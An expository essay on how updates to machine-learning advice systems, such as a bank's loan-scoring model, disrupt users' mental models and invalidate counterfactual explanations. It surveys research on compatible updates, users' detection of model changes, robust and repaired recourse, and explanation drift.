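1. People decide when to rely on a system's advice by using a mental model, which is their own picture of how the system works and when it errs. They build it from experience.
2. An update can change the system's behaviour in ways that single outputs don't reveal.
3. An explanation of one version doesn't say how it differs from the last.
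4. So a user could have a good explanation of every version and still not understand why the advice changed. Her mental model could also be out of date without her knowing it.

The premise about explanations is nearly true by definition for methods such as SHAP, which explain one model at a time. A user who has saved the old explanations can compare them with the new ones, as the officer did above, but she will only partly understand how the system changed. The premises about mental models and about what users can detect are empirical, and researchers have tested both.

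### A more accurate update that misleads a doctor

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who decides which patients should join a costly support programme when they leave hospital. She uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy who will be readmitted. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she may make wrong decisions about patients the old version would have predicted correctly. If one patient in five is elderly and all the errors fall on them, the new version is wrong about one elderly patient in ten.

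To test whether this happens to real people, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which paid online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn to predict Marvin's mistakes. For example, Marvin might always be wrong about blue squares.

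At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worwho accepted all its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A worker who had learned to accept its advice on everything except blue squares would earn 3.2 cents per object. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, it still got the same kind of object wrong. In another, it made errors on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. In a third, it began to make errors on objects it had previously got right.

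Workers in the third group did worse than people whose Marvin had never been updated, even though their Marvin was more accurate. Updates that introduced no new errors improved results.

An update could eliminate most of the worker's earnings. Suppose all the new errors fall among objects she has learned to accept, and she carries on as before. She still accepts 80% of all objects, but these now include the 15% that Marvin gets wrong. Her average earnings fall from 3.2 cents per object to 0.2 (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). If Marvin instead errs only on small blue squares, she keeps earning 3.2 cents without noticing any change, and earns 3.4 once she discovers that she can accept large blue squares.

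The experiment is good evidence that people can build a mental model of a system's errors and that an update can break it. But the game made learning easy, because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule and workers found out after every object whether they were right. The loan officer has to wait months or years to see whether a borrower repays, and she usually never finds out whether someone she rejected would have. By the time she learns where one version makes mistakes, the bank may have retrained the system many times.

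### Measuring compatibility

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. By analogy, Bansal and colleagues call an update to an AI system compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was. Few updates achieve this completely, so they define a score:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here *h*₁ is the old version and *h*₂ the new one. *A* is 1 if a version's recommendation for case *x* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the sums run over all the test cases. The score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

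Suppose the bank tests an update on 100 past loans whose outcomes it knows:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 72 / 80 = 0.90. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 88%, but the new version misjudges eight loans that the old one judged correctly. An update that kept all 80 correct answers and fixed eight of the 20 mistakes would also reach 88% accuracy, but its compatibility score would be 1. The officer would much prefer this second update.

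A high compatibility score isn't always reassuring, however. In the doctor's case, the old version was wrong for about 5% of patients and the new one for about 2%. Even if those groups don't overlap, both versions are right for about 93% of patients, so compatibility is at least 93/95, or about 0.98. But the few new errors are in the cases where she has stopped checking.

Bansal and colleagues define a stricter notion, local compatibility, which compares an update with a particular person's mental model. An update is locally compatible if the new version is right in every case where that person trusted the system and the old version was right. If elderly patients make up a fifth of all patients and the old version never erred on them, a score for those patients alone would be 0.90. Developers with many users can rarely track what each one trusts, so they are more likely to use the general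 score.

### Retraining for compatibility

Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues compared models trained on 200 examples with new ones trained on 5,000, in three domains, averaging over 500 runs. For credit risk, a simple statistical model improved from 0.72 to 0.77 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its compatibility score was 0.66, meaning that the new model was wrong on about a third of the cases the old one got right. A small neural network improved more, from 0.70 to 0.80, but its compatibility score was 0.63.

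The results varied a lot between domains. For predicting deaths in hospital, the simple model's compatibility was 0.40 and the network's was 0.76. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a much bigger step than a bank's monthly retraining, so routine updates are probably less disruptive than the ones tested.

To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues change what the training process penalises. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which is a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. They add a second term, which they call dissonance:

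L_c = L + λ · D

*D* equals the new model's loss on cases the old version got right, and zero on all others. λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as the same mistake elsewhere. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but simple imitation pushes it to copy the old mistakes too.

As λ increased, compatibility rose and accuracy eventually fell. With the simple model, the early gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, and later gains reduced it more. So a developer can usually avoid some of the disruption with little loss of accuracy, but would have to give up part of the improvement to avoid all of it.

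Hatherley accepts compatibility as a partial remedy but raises two difficulties. One is that compatibility can come at the expense of performance, and the point of updating is usually to keep performance from declining as the world changes. The other is that the compatibility score requires correct answers to compare with, and in some fields people don't agree on what those are. For example, sepsis has no universally accepted definition or diagnostic test.

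This second difficulty also arises in lending. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can calculate compatibility only for applicants it approved. An update could change the system's advice about people the bank used to reject without affecting the score. Because the score counts only correct answers, it also would not show whether a new version gives the same advice for different reasons.

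### Whether people notice

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), a study presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2025, tested whether people can tell that a model has changed. In each of eight trials, 252 online participants used search results from a face-recognition model to try to identify the person in a photograph from the American Civil War era. Software randomly picked one of two Microsoft models for each trial, one released in 2017 and the other in 2021. After each trial from the second on, participants said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous trial.

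On a benchmark the researchers ran, the new model found 76% of the correct matches and the old one found 54%. The new model returned an average of 20 results per search, compared with 378 for the old one, and participants could see the number of results when they compared trials.

Participants were right in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They said the model had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and 62% of the cases where it hadn't. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at identifying change than continuity. A simpler reading is that participants tended to say the model was different whether or not it had changed.

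People can adjust their behaviour to an update without noticing it. Participants didn't recognise the new model, but they rated it as more accurate, at 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old one. They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search and looked through fewer results.

These participants were new to the system, whereas Hatherley thinks update opacity is worst for people who know a system well. But the researchers asked them directly whether the model had changed, which should have made a change easier to detect than it would be for a loan officer, who has no particular reason to ask that question when looking at one application.

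A second study followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, the website on which the experiment was modelled. They knew about the new model, could switch between it and the old one, and kept diaries for two weeks. Seven generally favoured the new model, but their theories about how the two differed conflicted. Some thought the old model gave too much weight to hats. One thought the new model had started reading words on the photographs. Others found the old model slower, though both took the same time to retrieve results. Comparing the two versions let these users form preferences, but it didn't give them a reliable account of the difference.

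Users of chatbots often notice updates. Mohanty and colleagues mention the backlash when Replika, a companion chatbot, began to converse differently, and users made similar complaints in August 2025 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. A change in a chatbot's manner is easier to notice than a change in where it makes mistakes, because manner shows in nearly every reply, while mistakes appear only in some and are visible only to someone who knows the right answer. OpenAI had also announced the switch to GPT-5, so the complaints aren't evidence that people would have noticed it unprompted. Reports of unannounced changes may also be unreliable, since participants in the experiment so often perceived a change when there was none.

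### When the explanations change

For the experiments on explanations in *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) recruited participants online to make 30 predictions with an AI's help. Halfway through, the researchers told them that the model was being updated. From then on, all participants in an experiment still received the same recommendations, but the explanations differed between groups. Each explanation showed the two features that had contributed most to the prediction, according to SHAP. One group saw the features the old model would have used. For another group about half the features were different, and for a third nearly all were.

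In one experiment, 361 participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject the researchers expected them to know little about. In two others, participants predicted whether borrowers would default. In an earlier survey of 184 people, most considered income, credit score and loan amount relevant to this, but not the applicant's state or the month the loan was issued. For 394 participants, the less similar explanations replaced features that seemed irrelevant with relevant ones. For another 412, they did the opposite.

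Changing the explanations had no reliable effect on how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's. In the mushroom experiment, it had no reliable effect on their trust or satisfaction either. In the loan experiments, people who saw the biggest change were 0.38 standard deviations more satisfied than those whose explanations stayed the same if the new reasons seemed more sensible, and 0.39 less satisfied if they seemed less sensible.

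Self-reported trust moved in the same directions, by 0.27 and 0.20 standard deviations, but the intervals around these estimates just include zero. The effects were larger, about half a standard deviation in each direction, among participants who had correctly answered all three questions about how the old model worked.

Only 98 of the 361 participants in the mushroom experiment, and 232 of the 806 in the loan experiments, answered all three questions correctly, although each question was about a simple pattern they had just seen repeatedly. So the premise that people rely on a mental model needs some qualification. Many users may have only a vague idea of how a system works, which an update can do little to disrupt.

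Wang and Yin also found that the more people thought the explanations had changed, the more they thought the model's accuracy had improved. Participants got no feedback on accuracy, and within each experiment every group saw the same recommendations. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to be improvements, as advertisements for new products usually claim. If so, an officer who notices that the reasons beside the scores look unfamiliar might rely on the scores more, when she should be checking them.

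### Remedies and their limits

Hatherley considers three remedies that already exist for opaque models, three aimed more directly at updates, and the option of using simpler models. He finds limits in all of them:

| Remedy | What it offers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of single outputs | An approximate account of the current version's reasons | They don't compare versions, and can make wrong advice sound plausible |
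| Model reports | General information about performance and weaknesses | Developers often neglect to revise them, and they say little about a particular case |
| Performance tests | Evidence that the new version is better overall | The person and the system together may still do worse |
| Bi-factual explanations | An account of why two versions gave different answers | They would also be approximate, and give users more to read |
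| Update cards | A summary of what changed in each release | Frequent updates make them impractical, and they describe general features of the model |
| Compatible updates | Fewer new errors where the old version was right | They limit improvement and require known correct answers |
| Interpretable models | Reasoning that users can follow | They may be less accurate, though researchers dispute how often |

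A bi-factual explanation, unlike a counterfactual one, compares two things that actually happened, such as the scores in March and June. Hatherley notes that few researchers have worked on automatic methods for producing bi-factual explanations, although such explanations fit the applicant's question much better. He worries that these methods would share a weakness of existing ones, and cites a study in which heat maps looked convincing even when the network they were supposed to explain was untrained.

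Hatherley suggests that interpretable models could eliminate update opacity, and he thinks they may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until something better is available. Eliminating update opacity this way is plausible under his formal definition if users have access to both the old and new versions. But users could have both and still not know why the model changed, as the nightly table of points shows.

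### Objections

Computational reliabilism is the view that a person is justified in believing a reliable system's output, whether or not she understands its reasoning. One might argue on this basis that if an update makes the system more reliable, she should follow the new version and not worry about how it differs from the old one.

Hatherley answers that it is often unclear whether the system or the expert is more reliable. The system may be more reliable for the population as a whole and the expert for a particular group of patients, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. He adds that what matters is how well the person and the system do together.

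The evidence on joint performance is mixed. In the photograph experiment, people did only slightly better with the new model, even though its results were much better. They found 63% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56% for the old model, and were wrong about as often when they declared a match. In Bansal and colleagues' game, an incompatible update made performance worse, but it stabilised again as workers learned where the new version erred. A large, lasting improvement in accuracy could be worth a temporary disruption, unless the next update arrives before users have adjusted.

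In that game, the update harms workers who had learned when to overrule Marvin. A worker who accepted all of Marvin's advice would benefit whatever kind of errors the update introduced, because her average earnings would rise from zero to 1 cent per object. Accuracy alone may therefore be enough if people are meant to always follow the system, but the bank employs the loan officer to use her own judgement.

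Another objection is that human experts also change their minds without explaining why, so demanding more of software is a double standard. Hatherley concedes that update opacity can cause problems wherever it occurs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, unexplained changes to the rules on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But he thinks the problem is worse for machine learning systems, because a human expert can answer questions about her change of mind, small changes in what she knows rarely alter her judgements dramatically, and she affects fewer decisions. The first difference is less clear for chatbots, which will readily explain why their advice changed but may not give the real reason.

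Explaining updates may also seem pointless if people don't use explanations. Wang and Yin made the changes in their explanations unusually obvious and still found no reliable effect on how often people adopted the advice. They argue that subtler changes in real systems are even less likely to affect adoption.

However, the study's measure also counts cases where a participant agreed with the AI from the start. The recommendations also didn't depend on which explanations people saw, so the result doesn't show what users do when the advice changes too. Even if explanations didn't affect the officer's decisions, she would still need them to answer the applicant and to know whether a correction she entered last month has made any difference.

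### Telling users about changes

Users of adaptive software have long wanted this sort of information. In 2008, Alyssa Glass, Deborah McGuinness and Michael Wolverton published interviews with test users of CALO, an office assistant that learned from its users. The test users wanted to know what the system was doing and where its information came from, and some were frustrated because it seemed to ignore their feedback. That complaint is partly about updates, because a user who has corrected an adaptive system needs to know whether it has learned from her.

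In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues published a widely cited set of 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, two of which concern updates. Designers should update and adapt cautiously, limiting disruptive changes, and they should notify users when the system adds or updates capabilities. Compatible retraining is one way to follow the first guideline. The second clearly applies to the bank's new statement reader. It may not cover a monthly retraining that adds no capability but moves errors from one group of applicants to another, though that change may matter more to the officer.

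Mohanty and colleagues object that the guidelines give little detail about what a notice should contain. Their diary study suggests that labelling a model "new" is not enough, and they recommend describing tangible effects on users' work. Wang and Yin suggest highlighting which parts of an explanation have changed and saying why. Neither team tested whether such notices improve decisions. Companies that build products on someone else's model may also lack the information needed to write these notices. According to Mohanty and colleagues, major providers of face recognition often release updates without detailing how they affect particular uses.

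More detailed notices take longer to read, and Hatherley warns that they could overload people who already have difficult decisions to make. He thinks keeping update cards current is probably infeasible if a system changes every other day. Cursor releases several versions of its suggestion model a day, too many to expect programmers to read a notice about each one.

The bank could use local compatibility to send the officer fewer notices. It could record the kinds of application on which she routinely accepts the score, and test each new version on past loans of those kinds. If the new version did as well as the old one on them, the bank could leave the details in a log. Otherwise it could send her a short message: "Since 1 June, the score has been wrong more often about applicants over 60. Please check their files yourself." The doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example had no such warning.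 This method would not help with groups for which the bank has few known outcomes, and the bank would have to monitor how the officer works, which she might not like.

The bank could also keep the old version available for a while, as Civil War Photo Sleuth did and as OpenAI did for paying users after the complaints about GPT-4o. The officer could then look more closely at the files on which the versions disagree. But keeping an outdated version would also preserve its errors, and she would still have to work out which version to believe.

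## When a true explanation stops being true

A man who earns €3,000 a month and pays €1,380 of it towards his debts asks a bank for a loan. His debt ratio is 46%, and the officer turns him down. She passes on the system's counterfactual explanation that a debt ratio under 40% would have secured approval. He sells his car, pays off some of his debt and comes back ten months later with a ratio of 38%. By then the bank has retrained the system, which now requires a ratio under 35%, and the officer turns him down again.

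The explanation was true of the system when he got it but isn't true of the current version, so it has expired. An explanation can also be wrong from the start. Suppose the earlier version had set the limit at 36% for people with his employment history, and the method that generated the explanation had missed this. He would then have failed at 38% even if the bank had never updated the system. He can't tell which of these happened, but if the bank has kept the old version, it can find out by running his new application through it.

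An explanation that states its version and date never becomes false. "In March, the system would have approved you at under 40%" is still true in January, but it no longer describes the system the applicant is dealing with. Feature attributions go out of date in the same way, sometimes while the score stays the same, but an outdated counterfactual usually does more damage because people act on it, for example by selling their cars.

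### Description, prediction or promise

The bank might have meant its explanation as a description, a prediction or a promise. If it meant a description, it is committed only to having correctly described how the March version treated applications like his. If it meant a prediction that he will get the loan when he returns with a lower ratio, it needs some evidence about its future updates and should warn him if it learns that the limit is about to change. If it meant a promise, it must approve him at 38% whatever the current version recommends.

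An explanation can describe a system accurately and still lead someone to a false prediction. If the bank had already scheduled the stricter version when the officer gave him the explanation, the explanation was accurate about the current system but misleading about his prospects.

Researchers have long written about "recourse", their term for advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision, as a promise. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, say that a bank must be able to "honor that recourse" when someone follows it in full and reapplies. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) warns that a lender that can't keep such promises will harm people and lose its credibility. But a counterfactual computed in the usual way only describes what would change the current model's decision.

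### The formal condition

Let M_t(x) be 1 if version *t* of the system approves application *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. For a rejected application, the basic counterfactual is the cheapest change that reverses the decision:

x′ = arg min c(x, x′), subject to M_t(x′) = 1

Here *c* measures the effort or distance of getting from *x* to *x*′. The counterfactual is valid under version *t* by construction. It has expired under a later version *s* if M_s(x′) = 0, and nothing in the definition prevents this. Minimizing *c* makes it more likely, because the search stops just past the boundary between rejection and approval, where a small shift of the boundary can undo the result.

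*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) pointed out that existing methods assumed that the model stays fixed and that only the applicant's own actions change anything. In the same year, *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* tested what happens when developers update models after the data shifts, and found that updates could invalidate the advice of leading methods.

Advice can also fail while the model stays the same. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out that improving a debt ratio can take months, during which inflation and interest rates change the applicant's other figures. The man might get his ratio down to 38% and find that his savings have shrunk. The paper also shows that today's best advice is sure to stay the best only if the world is stationary, which roughly means that averages and patterns of variation don't change over time.

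### Advice with a safety margin

The first line of defence is to recommend a bigger change than the current version requires. Upadhyay and colleagues proposed a method called ROAR, which they believed was the first to make recourse robust to changes in the model. It looks for the application *x*″ that minimises

max ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λ · c(x, x″)

The maximum is over a set of possible changes δ to the model, such as every change that moves each weight by no more than a fixed amount. The loss ℓ is high when the changed model M_δ is far from approving *x*″, and λ sets how much the cost to the applicant counts. The software alternates between finding the change that most harms the current advice and adjusting the advice to withstand it.

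Suppose the bank expects its limit on the debt ratio to move by up to five points within a year. The robust advice would then be for the man to get below 35%. He would have to cut his monthly repayments by €330, to €1,050, when a cut of €180 would satisfy the March version. He would still fail if the limit fell to 33%, and if it stayed at 40%, he would have cut his repayments by €150 a month more than he needed to.

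Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on data about 2,102 small-business loans in California from 1989 to 2012, using one model for an initial part of the data and another for a shifted part. With a simple statistical model, the standard method that required the smallest changes gave advice that always worked under the first model but worked for only 16% of applicants under the second. ROAR's advice worked for 98%, but the average distance from the original application, measured as the sum of changes to all features, rose from 1.50 to 3.14. Another standard method required an even larger average change, 3.57, yet its advice still worked in only 31% of cases, so larger changes help only if they are in the right direction.

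A margin may burden some people more than others. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) show that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern in its training data, more robust advice has to lead to regions where favourable outcomes dominate, which tend to be where the majority group is. A lender with mostly salaried customers might steer a self-employed woman towards a salaried job, even though plenty of self-employed people repay. In tests on dozens of datasets, advice that survived updates more often usually also burdened groups more unequally, counting both the effort of following the advice and each group's rejection rate. Some methods kept pushing people further after this had stopped making the advice more durable.

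No fixed margin is enough for every future. De Toni and colleagues prove this for a related kind of robust advice, which tolerates errors of limited size in the applicant's own data. However large the tolerance, some trend will make the advice fail if the applicant takes long enough to act.

### Repairing advice as the model changes

Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* that robust methods prepare an explanation for one limited change, whereas a model that learns from a stream of data changes repeatedly. So they store each explanation and repair it as the model changes.

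They tested this on three artificial data streams, Rotating Hyperplane, Sine and SEA, in which the correct answers drift gradually. In Rotating Hyperplane, for example, the boundary between the two classes rotates. They used 1,000 cases from each stream to train a classifier and generate the first counterfactuals, then kept training the classifier on another 2,000. One classifier was an online form of logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The other was an adaptive Hoeffding tree, a decision tree built for streams. They ran every combination five times.

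After every ten new cases, the software checks each stored counterfactual *x*′. If the current model would now approve the original application *x*₀, the counterfactual is no longer needed and the software retires it. If the model rejects *x*′, or gives approval a probability below 0.6, the software moves *x*′ a small step:

x′ ← x′ + α · d, where d = (λᵤû + λᵣr̂) / ‖λᵤû + λᵣr̂‖

The arrow r̂, the proximity term, points from *x*′ back to *x*₀ and keeps the advice close to where the person started. The arrow û corrects for either validity or plausibility. A validity correction points in the direction in which approval becomes more likely, which the software finds by fitting a simple linear model around *x*′, much as LIME does. A plausibility correction points towards nearby recent cases that had the desired outcome and that the model classifies correctly. Both arrows have length 1, so the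 weights λᵤ = 2 and λᵣ = 1 give the correction twice the influence of the proximity term. With equal weights, only about 80% to 85% of the repaired counterfactuals were valid at the end, compared with over 99% at these settings. The step size α is 0.05, on features scaled from 0 to 1.

Kostrzewa and colleagues tried two variants. One makes only plausibility corrections. The other makes validity corrections when advice needs repair, and otherwise a plausibility correction at every 60th check. They compared both with leaving the counterfactuals frozen and with generating new ones at the end. The original counterfactuals came from RobX, a method designed to produce robust ones. These are the shares that were valid under the final model:

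| Stream and classifier | Frozen | Repaired for plausibility only | Repaired for validity and plausibility | Regenerated with RobX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane, logistic regression | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hyperplane, tree | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Sine, logistic regression | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sine, tree | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| SEA, logistic regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
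| SEA, tree | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So most robust counterfactuals can become invalid within 2,000 cases, though almost none needed repair on the SEA stream. The frozen results for the tree on Rotating Hyperplane varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

Two simpler ways of regenerating counterfactuals matched or beat repair on validity. One picks the nearest known case that the model approves, and the other, Growing Spheres, searches outwards from the original application. Both reached a validity of 1.00 everywhere and stayed closer to the original application. On Rotating Hyperplane with logistic regression, the average distance was 0.28 for Growing Spheres and 0.57 for the repaired counterfactuals. But only 49% of the recent cases around the Growing Spheres counterfactuals had the desired outcome, compared with 92% and 100% for the two kinds of repair. The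 case for repair therefore depends on whether the applicant values this added plausibility enough to make changes about twice as large.

The running times don't settle the matter either. For the tree on Rotating Hyperplane, 200 rounds of repair took 2.4 seconds with plausibility corrections alone and 2.8 seconds with both kinds. Growing Spheres took 2.7 seconds for eight rounds, and RobX took 8.4 seconds for one. On SEA, the times in the same order were 2.5, 2.7, 4.7 and 6.7 seconds. Repair was clearly faster than RobX, but eight rounds of the nearest-case method took only 0.05 seconds. One round of Growing Spheres took about a third of a second on Rotating Hyperplane, so a bank that needed new advice only when somebody asked could save time by regenerating it. Repair makes more sense when the original generator is slow or no longer available.

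Kostrzewa and colleagues describe the work as an initial proof of concept. The data were synthetic, with few features, and the drift was gradual. If a bank changed a rule overnight, small steps might leave the stored advice out of date for some time. The repair rule also doesn't hold any feature fixed, so a bank would have to add constraints to rule out impossible changes. No users took part, so the experiments don't show whether anyone could follow advice that keeps changing.

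### People who have already acted

A repaired explanation comes too late for the man with the 38% ratio. The bank can tell him that the limit is now 35%, but he has already sold the car. De Toni and colleagues make the same objection to recomputing advice when someone returns, because the new advice also takes time to follow and may expire before the person has followed it.

The repair rule also has a flaw from his point of view. Its proximity term pulls the advice towards the original application, with its ratio of 46%, although he is now at 38%. Once someone has started to act, it makes more sense to measure distance from where he is now. Nobody acts in the experiments, and Kostrzewa and colleagues report the distance from the repaired advice to the original application but not to the old advice. That second distance is the extra work for someone who has followed the old advice exactly.

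Repair can still help people who are partway through following the advice, but the bank needs another answer for those who have finished. If the man had heard about the new limit when his ratio was 43%, he could have decided, before selling anything, whether he could reach 35%. The bank would have to notify him, though, and after hundreds of small corrections, it would need to choose which ones justified a letter.

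### An expiry date

The bank could say how long its advice will hold. A date is easy to understand, but the bank has to know enough about the future to choose one.

*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for generating advice meant to last for a chosen number of application rounds. It covers competitions with a fixed number of places, where advice can expire because other people follow it. In the paper's example, four people apply for two places, and the lower successful score is 0.51. The system tells both rejected applicants to reach 0.51. Both do, but a newcomer scores higher, so only one of the two gets in.

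Their software learns by trial and error in a simulation. One part chooses a target score high enough to last, and the other works out which changes would get an applicant there, preferring the easier ones. When the simulated applicants aimed at the last successful score, as standard methods recommend, only about 40% of those who reached it and reapplied were accepted. The new method could raise this above 80%, but fewer applicants managed to follow its advice. That number fell further the longer the advice had to last, so very long-lasting advice may be usable by hardly anyone. Ceccon and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee that the learning process will find a good solution. Advice going out of date in this way is less of a problem when a bank lends to everyone who qualifies.

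De Toni and colleagues instead calculate advice for the date when the person expects to be ready, using a forecast of how applicants' circumstances will change, so the date becomes part of the advice. They also prove that nobody can calculate the ideal advice for a particular individual in advance unless the future is fully determined. Their practical method relies on what usually happens to similar people and on a forecast that may be wrong.

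### A probability of remaining valid

The bank could also tell the applicant how likely the advice is to still work after the model changes. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) estimates this by training a sample of alternative models and counting how many still approve the counterfactual. The method uses that count to calculate a cautious lower bound on the true probability. If the bound is below the level the user asked for, the software adjusts the counterfactual until the bound reaches that level. The paper used 32 models, the number needed to certify a probability of 90% with 95% confidence.

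In tests on data about home-equity credit, counterfactuals from Growing Spheres remained valid for 75% of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Setting a target of 90% raised validity to 90%, while the average distance from the original application rose only from 2.78 to 2.91. When the models were trained on different random samples of the same data, setting the same target raised validity from 79% to 88% and the average distance to 4.50.

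The 90% guarantee holds only if the next update resembles the changes the bank tested. Testing on new random samples of last year's borrowers doesn't cover a recession, for example. The guarantee also applies to a single update, but the man returned after ten monthly ones. If each update independently had a 90% chance of leaving his advice valid, the chance of it staying valid through all ten would be about 35%. Real updates aren't independent, but a bank that quotes a probability should still say what period it covers.

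### Honouring the old terms

The bank could keep its word and lend to the man at 38%, because he acted on its advice and the bank chose when to update. Ganesh and colleagues describe recourse as an "implicit contract" and object that under robust methods only the applicant has to work to keep it.

They propose that the bank help by training several equally accurate models at each update and deploying the one that keeps the most earlier advice valid. If each acceptable model has a probability *p* of approving a returning applicant, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen models approves him is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.2 and ten models, that is 89%. But the bank can deploy only one model, and the one that approves him may reject someone else who also followed her advice. In their experiments, choosing among ten models kept more advice valid than taking one at random, and choosing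 among 100 did better still, but even then some advice could fail. This method also helps him only at this bank, whereas advice with a wide margin may help him with other lenders too.

This works best when the limit moved only because retraining happened to produce one acceptable model rather than another. If recent borrowers with ratios between 35% and 40% have been defaulting in large numbers, there may be no accurate model that approves him. The bank could still override the system and lend, but it would expect to lose money, and he might be left with a debt he can't repay.

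Advice can also destroy the pattern it relies on. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, and the retrained model stops using it. In a test based on college admissions data, acceptance rates among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. Acceptance rates did not fall for people whose advice only recommended changes to the causes of good results. König and colleagues had deliberately made the superficial changes easier, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often this happens. They also construct a case in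 which even advice about causes invalidates itself.

The man lowered his debt ratio by paying off debt, which leaves him better able to repay a new loan, but someone else could reach the same 38% by moving a debt into a sister's name. A bank that had promised approval to anyone under 40% would have to lend to both. It would do better to promise approval for a specific action by a specific date: "If you repay enough debt to bring your ratio below 40% by 31 January, and your income has not fallen, we will approve this loan even if our system has changed." Mortgage lenders already accept a similar risk when they hold an interest rate for a fixed number of weeks. The bank would have to limit how many of these letters it sends, since each is a bet that its next model's decisions won't differ too much from the current one's.

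## The same advice for different reasons

A loan applicant submits the same documents in June and September and scores 72 both times. Most of his points come from the steady income on his bank statements in June, but from the name of his employer in September. He works at a local shipyard whose workers have nearly always repaid their loans. The following spring, the shipyard starts laying people off, but the system keeps awarding points for working there.

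Explanation drift is a change in the reasons behind a system's answers while the answers stay the same. The man who sold his car learned that his explanation was out of date when the bank rejected him again. With explanation drift, people get no such sign, because the score and the recommendation haven't changed.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal it

Suppose the bank tests both versions on 1,000 past loans. They give the same advice on 960 of them, and that advice is right 880 times. On the other 40, each version is right 20 times. Each version is therefore right on 900 loans, an accuracy of 90%. The compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one also gets right, is also high, at 880/900, or about 0.98. The test can barely distinguish a version that relies on steady income from one that relies on a job at the shipyard, because the two nearly always went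 together in these loans.

The difference matters once the two stop occurring together. The officer has heard about the layoffs and would discount the score if she knew it depended on the shipyard, but she may not notice that on her own. In Wang and Yin's experiments, when the explanations changed but the recommendations stayed the same, people followed the advice about as often as before.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, created such a shortcut deliberately. Small language models learned to judge whether film reviews were positive, or whether a sentence answered a question. In 80% of the training examples, an artificial word at the start gave away the answer. The validation texts lacked this word, yet after three of the five rounds of training the models still classified 84% to 90% of them correctly, only 2 to 5 points below models trained without the giveaway. But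 on examples that contained the word, its share of the attribution grew and peaked at around the third round. Someone who saw only the accuracy of the affected models would have had little reason to suspect a shortcut.

### Forgetting and replay

Most research on explanation drift comes from continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for every task, so training on a new task can overwrite what it needs for an old one. Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2024), in *Drifting explanations in continual learning*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, two digits at a time. After the fifth pair, it classified only 20% of all test digits correctly, about what it would score if it could recognise only the last pair. A network of the same design that learned all ten digits together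 reached 97%.

The usual remedy is to keep a small sample of old examples and mix them into later training, which researchers call replay. Replay raised the digit network's accuracy to 85%. The bank could include some old loan files in each month's training. But replay only rewards the system for getting the old files right, which it can do by using the employer's name.

### Storing the old reasons

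Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, tried to preserve the reasons too. After each task, their method stores some of the images along with a saliency map for each, which is a heat map of how much each region contributed to the network's answer. Later training minimises

L = L_task + average ‖S(x) − S_ref(x)‖₁

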